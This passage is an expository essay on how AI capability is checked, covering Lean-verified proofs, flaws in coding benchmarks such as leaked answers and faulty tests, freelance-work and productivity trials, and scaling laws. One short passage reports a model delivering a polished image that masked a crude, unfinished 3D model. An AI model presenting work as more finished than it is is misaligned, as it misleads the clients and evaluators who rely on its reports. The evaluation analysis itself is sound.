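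A machine's failures can also mislead. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *PNAS* in 2020 that researchers who compare people with machines often mistake a limit on performance for a lack of competence. He borrowed from animal research the idea of a species-fair comparison, which gives both sides a test they are equipped to take. His main examples came from image recognition, where engineers can make meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as, say, a robin. Such errors don't prove that the network sees nothing as people do, because people were not limited to the network's fixed list of labels. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such patterns and made them choose between the network's label and another from the list, they tended to pick the network's.

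Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or fitting the task to each. For the Tower of Hanoi, a researcher could ask people to dictate 255 moves without touching a disk and see how many also "collapse" at 8 disks. For the damaged proteins, a fair test would need AlphaFold to have an output meaning that a chain does not fold, and a laboratory would have to make some of the chains to find out which ones fold.

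## Results that anyone can check

Some problems have answers that anyone can check at a desk. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct, whether they came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. By contrast, only a laboratory experiment can show whether AlphaFold 3's prediction for a damaged protein is right.

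A deciphered letter is nearly as easy to check as a factorisation, because a wrong key is very unlikely to produce several pages of consistent French. A mathematical proof is correct if each line follows from the lines before it. Calling such results "simulated" makes little difference. As with simulated addition, an imitation of a factorisation is a factorisation if the factors multiply to the original number.

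The RSA challenge numbers are a public test of this kind. Each is the product of two secret primes, and the difficulty of finding such primes protects much of the world's encrypted traffic. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its Devin agent, and on 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits, about 270 digits, with Claude. According to the cryptography site PostQuantum.com, the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. This was good engineering that needed no new theory of factoring. A laptop can multiply the factors almost instantly, so nobody has to take either company's word. Weis also estimated that many organisations could now break 1024-bit keys, but multiplication can't check that claim.

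### How Lean checks a proof

Long proofs are harder to check than factors. Referees can take months over one and still miss a gap. Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, lets a computer do the checking. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users in 2021 to check a complicated proof of his, and they confirmed it.

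Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*. The proof gives *a* + *b* as the number whose double is their sum, and cites a library theorem that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, then checks that the theorem exists, that it applies to these numbers, and that the result is exactly the statement to be proved. A language model can therefore guess at steps, because the kernel rejects the proof if any step fails.

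Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) acknowledges that using one computer to check another's work sounds circular. But Lean's kernel applies fixed rules, not the statistical methods of a language model. Although Lean has had bugs, programmers have written separate versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

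*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, on the Italian site noze, describes three things that the kernel leaves for people to look into:

- **Axioms.** A file can declare extra assumptions. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes, and a normal proof relies on at most three standard axioms.
- **Shortcuts.** An author can mark a step as unproved and carry on, and everything built on that step is then unproved too.
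- **The statement.** The kernel checks that the proof proves the statement written in Lean. Whether that statement is the famous conjecture is a matter of translation.

The third is the most dangerous because a mistake there produces no error message. In Lean, for example, subtraction of counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and an author who forgets this can write a formula that doesn't mean what they intended. An author might also accidentally require a number to be both below 3 and above 5. Lean would then accept a proof of anything about such numbers, since there are none. Lean community members have recommended writing the theorem statement in advance, in a file that uses only Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems, and then comparing any claimed proof with that file. Other tests use the same precaution to prevent people from choosing the standard after seeing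 the result.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can, in a finite time, develop a singularity, where the smooth description breaks down. *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that translating the argument into Lean and checking it took 17 more hours.

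Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families, from about 4,000 problems that the company had given to one model. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded about once in eleven tries. A low success rate matters much less when a computer can identify the correct results. But only about 42 per cent of the principal results came with formal proofs, according to *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (2026), so a computer couldn't check them all. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all from the part of the release without Lean proofs.

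The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, was among the results that had a proof. It concerns lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns on a clock with *p* hours. Suppose some choice of the unknowns satisfies 99 per cent of the equations. The conjecture says that, for large enough *p*, even finding a choice that satisfies 1 per cent is NP-hard. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard too. The same release included a proof that L = BPL, which roughly means that flipping coins gives no extra power to a computer with very little memory.

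On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. The conjecture is that waves can't stay sharply focused for long. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that the model produced the proof on 18 October and that the Lean version was ready the next day. People had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension, and it also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before.

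The same announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists had used since 1999 to argue that certain problems have no method much faster than those already known. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reported that Anthropic published its own disproof within hours. Neither company's method is faster in practice, but researchers had been wrong to assume that no better method existed.

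### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even whole numbers and at points whose real part is ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no conventional paper.

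The check took about a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file and found no errors. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that three separately written checkers accepted the proof, one of them in a little over three minutes. Five files at first exceeded one checker's limit on computing steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The proof used only the three standard axioms. On 21 November Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument.

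The translation of the hypothesis into Lean was also sound. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, part of a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, not an easier one. The proof also covers a generalised version for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that it does not cover the broadest form of the conjecture.

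On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a second proof, a draft of about 900 pages that he had written without AI over almost 12 years. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former supervisor, found it credible and without major gaps, but it was unfinished, and experts will need months to go through it. Readers can follow Masullo's reasoning but can't yet be sure that it works, whereas they could be sure that Alpöge's proof worked before they could follow its reasoning.

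### Whether the theorem is the one announced

The autumn's other Millennium result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as exact mathematics in four dimensions, and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence, and it gave the documents to five outside physicists, including David Gross, Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, explains that they had checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines, matched the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. The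 mass gap was still unproved in late November, and Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, guessed that a solution was "pretty far off".

The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the theorem doesn't even settle the existence half of the problem. Physicists approach the theory through approximations on a grid, then make the grid finer and the region larger. One can sometimes prove that a sequence of these approximations has a limit without learning much about that limit or whether another sequence would reach a different one. The official prize text doesn't accept this "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes properties of the limit, and Woit holds that OpenAI's proof establishes none that are strong enough. The accompanying paper concedes that it doesn't prove uniqueness.

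Woit's objection deserves a detailed answer, though Jaffe wrote that prize text with Witten and sat on the committee that accepted the result. Both sides can agree that the Lean code is correct. They disagree about which sentence in the prize rules it satisfies, and a proof checker can't settle that. Woit has a stronger complaint about the rest of the announcement, where OpenAI spoke of a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), written after the committee published the remaining documents, he points out that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs.

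In a study published on 6 October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem does not follow the argument in the company's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, by a different proof. Readers who trusted the paper because of the code were therefore relying on an argument that the code had not verified.

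### Old answers, borrowed ideas

A proof can pass every check without being new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published proofs that he had missed. The search was useful, and those proofs would presumably have passed a proof checker, but the model hadn't discovered them.

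In late November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 and wrote the proof in Lean. Bloom was impressed that Aristotle had worked without help, but said the proof was short and relatively easy, and might have been in the training data. According to udn's *科學人／AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！人類數學家最終堡壘已被攻克？* (2025), the proof covered a weaker version of the problem.

These doubts soon became harder to defend. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper explaining it. Specialists had kept working on the conjecture, so it was very unlikely to have a forgotten solution.

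Judging how new an idea is still takes an expert. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the methods in the proof of the full hypothesis looked quite different to him at first glance. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying its proof with Khot and others. She traced the advance to a new kind of code for detecting errors in data, and lectured on it for three hours. Her husband Scott Aaronson (2026), also a computer scientist, posted her account in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*.

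A proof often combines new ideas with borrowed ones, which makes credit hard to divide. The Yang–Mills committee said OpenAI's work had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University had developed the underlying techniques in the 1980s, and Witten thought ten researchers like him would have finished the job by the 1990s. For Navier–Stokes, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story because their strategy made the solution possible.

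Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Alpöge and had used OpenAI's models, asked whether his own data had helped produce the proof. In a reply quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data had improved its models. Checking the proof cannot answer Buckmaster's question. Answering it would take the kind of records that the earlier proposal for crediting AI scientists requires, and only OpenAI has them.

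Alpöge, the named author of the Riemann proof, says that he chose the directions and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether its prize can go to a person and an AI. Its rules, which predate this kind of AI, also require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

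### A proof that nobody understands

Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Scholze, quoted in *End of Civilization News* (2026), another of Woit's posts, says the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. Eugenia Cheng made the same point, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), by saying that flying a helicopter to the top of Everest would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering.

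As with the passenger earlier, though, the helicopter does reach the summit. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those theorems now hold without that assumption, whether or not anybody has read the 17 million lines. Cheng's objection is a good reason not to call the proof human mathematics, but it gives no reason to doubt anything that follows from the proof.

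The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Other people soon cut the Riemann proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) reports, and leading mathematicians have begun to follow it. In November, Aaronson said he believed an AI proof of one of his own conjectures because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had already gone through it and understood it. The certificate alone would have established that the proof was correct, but the experts' understanding allowed four of them to write an explanation that other people can build on.

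Understanding a result also protects against misreading it. Aaronson's conjecture says that quantum computers have no large advantage on one type of problem, where few experts expected one. The theorem was correct and machine-checked, but a well-known computer scientist told his followers that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. He later partly withdrew the remark.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of checking. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told HeadTopics that the Yang–Mills proof was possible because the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could verify the answer line by line (*Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, 2026). Quantum gravity, the unfinished theory that would join gravity to quantum physics, has no agreed statement to prove. Most paid work doesn't either. For example, customers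 who ask for better software rarely define "better" formally.

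## Performance on tests and performance at work

Good software has no formal definition, so AI companies usually report a benchmark score as evidence that their systems can program. The strength of that evidence depends on what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A maths exam written in difficult English has poor construct validity for pupils who are still learning the language, because it partly measures their English.

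Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this weakness to some degree, because each measures something related to capability but not identical to it. The scales are also uneven. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 40 to 50 per cent on a benchmark is as large an improvement as going from 80 to 90.

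A test score can mislead because the answers have leaked, because the grading is faulty, or because the tasks are tidier than real ones. CASP avoids leaks by testing on unpublished protein structures. Programming benchmarks have had all three problems.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an issue, usually a user's report of a bug, that a programmer has since fixed. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change. Tests that the model doesn't see then check the change. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

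Many of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of them and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard score in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that 59.4 per cent of these had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any person or machine to solve.

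Most of the faults were in the tests. In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool show type information, and its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer could complete the task without creating a function of that name, but the solution would fail the tests. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original programmer had fixed three together and the tests checked all three.

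About 82 of the problems are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 per cent, and the best models were already within three points of that.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect on scores. The projects and their fixes are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only its reference number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software might have added it. Like Kevin with vases he has already seen,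 the model was right for a reason that wouldn't help it with a new problem.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In eight months the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited those tasks, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

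If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and the best model passed 80.3 per cent, then at least a tenth of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that the model passed. The human reviewers judged that 9.4 per cent of the benchmark had tests that barely checked the requested feature, so an unfinished fix could pass. Other broken tasks had requirements that the model may have guessed or remembered. The faults make some scores too low and others too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

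### Whether the maintainer would accept the change

Code that nobody wants to keep can still pass sound tests. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from a machine.

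Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. They approved only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent approval scores 50. On this scale the automatic grader's scores were on average 24 points higher than the maintainers'. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others didn't fix the bug or broke something else.

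The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because a human programmer normally gets comments and a chance to revise. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults and doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

METR also checked changes that had failed the tests, and the maintainers approved such a change in only one of 27 issues. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found that many tests reject correct work. The two samples were different, and a maintainer can reject a change as untidy even if it fixes the bug and failed only because a test was faulty. But the disagreement is a good reason not to treat either percentage as exact.

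Cognition has built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainers' decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the first version's tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading, which combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist covering correctness, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model.

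FrontierCode's construct validity is probably better than SWE-bench's, because it rejects working code that a project wouldn't want. But it still replaces the maintainer's decision with a scoring rule. Each task is also a single issue that somebody has already chosen and described, so the benchmark doesn't test deciding what to work on, which is a large part of a programmer's job.

### Projects that clients paid for

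The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, tests AI on jobs from the freelance market. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Together they took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and just under $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's files with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good.

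At the release, the best system scored 2.5 per cent, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. All three models are older than Fable 5.2.

Better models explain only part of the rise, because the testing conditions also improved. Each system now has up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticises the work and sends it back for revision. The spending limit is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Testing under these conditions is a legitimate way to measure capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense, as long as the conditions are stated, but the change makes the old and new scores hard to compare.

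One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. The picture made the design look finished, and an evaluator would have to open the 3D file to see that it was not.

AI judges are bad at this sort of inspection. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched that of human judges, then tried it on two newer models. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 per cent, compared with 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automatic judge can be useful for comparing systems even when its scores greatly overstate how much work they can do.

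Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to accompany real usefulness. But they point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that a machine could do a whole job. Naam is harsher in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents doing much worse on real work than their test results suggest.

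### Two trials with programmers

None of these scores measure how much faster people work with a machine's help. METR tried to measure that in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task, because they might otherwise have saved it for the easy tasks, or the hard ones, and distorted the comparison. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

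The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

The trial found a slowdown among people working on large projects they knew well, where an AI assistant probably has the least to add. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. The trial didn't show that AI would slow down a newcomer to such a project or someone starting a new program.

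In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
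| From August 2025 | 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The slowdown had apparently disappeared, but both newer intervals include zero, so the second trial doesn't establish a speed-up by itself. METR thinks the true gain was larger than these figures, because the trial kept losing the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Recorded times also became unreliable, because people did other work while an agent was running.

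A blogger's reanalysis gives this explanation some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 per cent speed-up overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Most of the missing tasks were ones developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, but we can't tell from the data how much larger the gain would have been if developers had submitted them.

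### Records of use

To gather evidence without asking anyone to give up AI, METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. These figures are far higher than any in the trials, but they depend on a model's estimates for work that nobody did without AI, and they cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent.

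Time saved can also exaggerate the benefit of AI. A researcher may use AI to build in minutes an interactive chart that would have taken days, but might never have made it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI. They estimated about twice as much in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as much a year earlier. These estimates may be unreliable, since the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

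The largest self-reported productivity gains come from Anthropic, whose internal research METR examined for 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best unreleased model estimated they were about 12 times as productive. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

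It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Some records of use are easier to interpret because the effect is so large. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and so had an interest in the story. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer did most of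 the work with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

AI agents are unusually well suited to rewriting software because the old program does what the new one should do, so engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. People are also more likely to write about rewrites that succeed, and a fast rewrite may contain faults that take years to appear. These rewrites are therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps an average programmer, but they show that some very large jobs now take much less time.

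A randomised trial separates the effect of AI from the choice of task, which records of use can't do. But a trial takes months and describes the tools of the time. METR's first result concerned Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and people who quote it in late 2026 as a finding about AI in general are misusing it. Records keep up with the tools but don't show what would have happened without them. That matters less when the effect is large. A 20 per cent gain can be an illusion, as the developers' was, but no plausible mistake about how the work would have gone without AI would explain away 535,000 lines in 11 days.

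### Simulated miles and real roads

Test performance is easier to compare with real performance in driving than in programming, because injuries are easier to count than good code. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has tested its software over billions of simulated miles. The simulations reproduce the road layout, other traffic and what the car's sensors would detect, but nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash. Only real roads can show whether the software drives as well there.

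In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The evidence is observational, because Waymo had to estimate how often people would have crashed on similar roads, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. But that estimate would have to be more than five times too high to remove the difference, which seems unlikely. The record is much less informative about deaths, because American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, or only about three in 270 million.

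On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, according to Carscoops, the company had issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it couldn't yet fix.

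The crash figures and the ban are compatible. Entering a closed road without hitting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash, so Waymo's cars could make this mistake repeatedly and keep an excellent crash record. The figures are good evidence that the cars injure people less often than human drivers do in the conditions where they have mostly driven. To judge whether the cars respond properly to police officers and road closures, regulators would need a separate count of those encounters.

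## How far capability can be predicted from trends

Benchmark scores and crash records describe systems that already exist. Researchers predict how next year's systems will perform by plotting past results against time, or against the resources used for each system, and extending the line. This works very well for some quantities and badly for others.

### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its average error, the loss, is the mean of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in the computation used for training, the amount of training text and the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the model. For computation *C* the formula is

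L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. The exponents for model size and text were 0.076 and 0.095, as long as nothing else was holding the model back.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which gives 1.78. A thousand times the computation gives 1.42, and halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) the computation. Researchers often convert a loss L to perplexity, e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In this example, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 5.9 with ten times the computation and to 4.1 with a thousand times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity in November 2026 and proposed using it to help pace AI development.

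The curve is reliable enough to plan with. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Estimates of the best balance between model size and training text were less stable. Kaplan's results suggested using most extra computation for bigger models, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. Their Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion and had used about as much computation.

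A scaling law also does not predict dates. Using one to make a forecast for 2028 requires estimating how much computation people will buy, and that growth has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

It is harder to predict performance on a particular task from the loss, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to a multiplication. A model whose loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0 would have learned to multiply, but its overall loss would fall by only 0.00005, too little to notice on the curve. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the whole curve may be made up of sudden gains like this one. If a model learns separate skills one at a time, starting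 with the most frequently useful, thousands of these gains can add up to a smooth power law.

GPT-4 broke a trend on one task, in which models had to judge whether someone had been right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome suggested otherwise. Successively larger OpenAI models had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 got nearly all of the questions right.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

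In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected many examples. GPT-3's smaller versions, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

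Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in capability come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all be right. A model that gets each step right 50 per cent of the time completes the whole task about one time in a thousand (0.5^10), which looks like zero on a small test. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, at 90 per cent about 35, and at 95 per cent about 60. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a flat line followed by a steep climb in the whole-task score. The same effect made models seem to collapse on taller Towers of Hanoi.

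Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's performance on arithmetic rose smoothly with model size when they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. By scoring image-recognition networks harshly enough, they produced apparent emergence there too, where nobody had reported it.

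This explains the shape of many of the curves, but the forecasting problem remains. A person who wants a sum done needs every digit right, so the climb from 11 to 60 per cent is a real change in what the model is good for. Forecasting that change requires knowing the model's accuracy on each step, and so knowing the steps beforehand, which is easy for addition and hard for writing a legal brief. Wei's group had noticed that the models' underlying error fell before their scores rose, but pointed out that this didn't let them predict the size at which scores would rise sharply.

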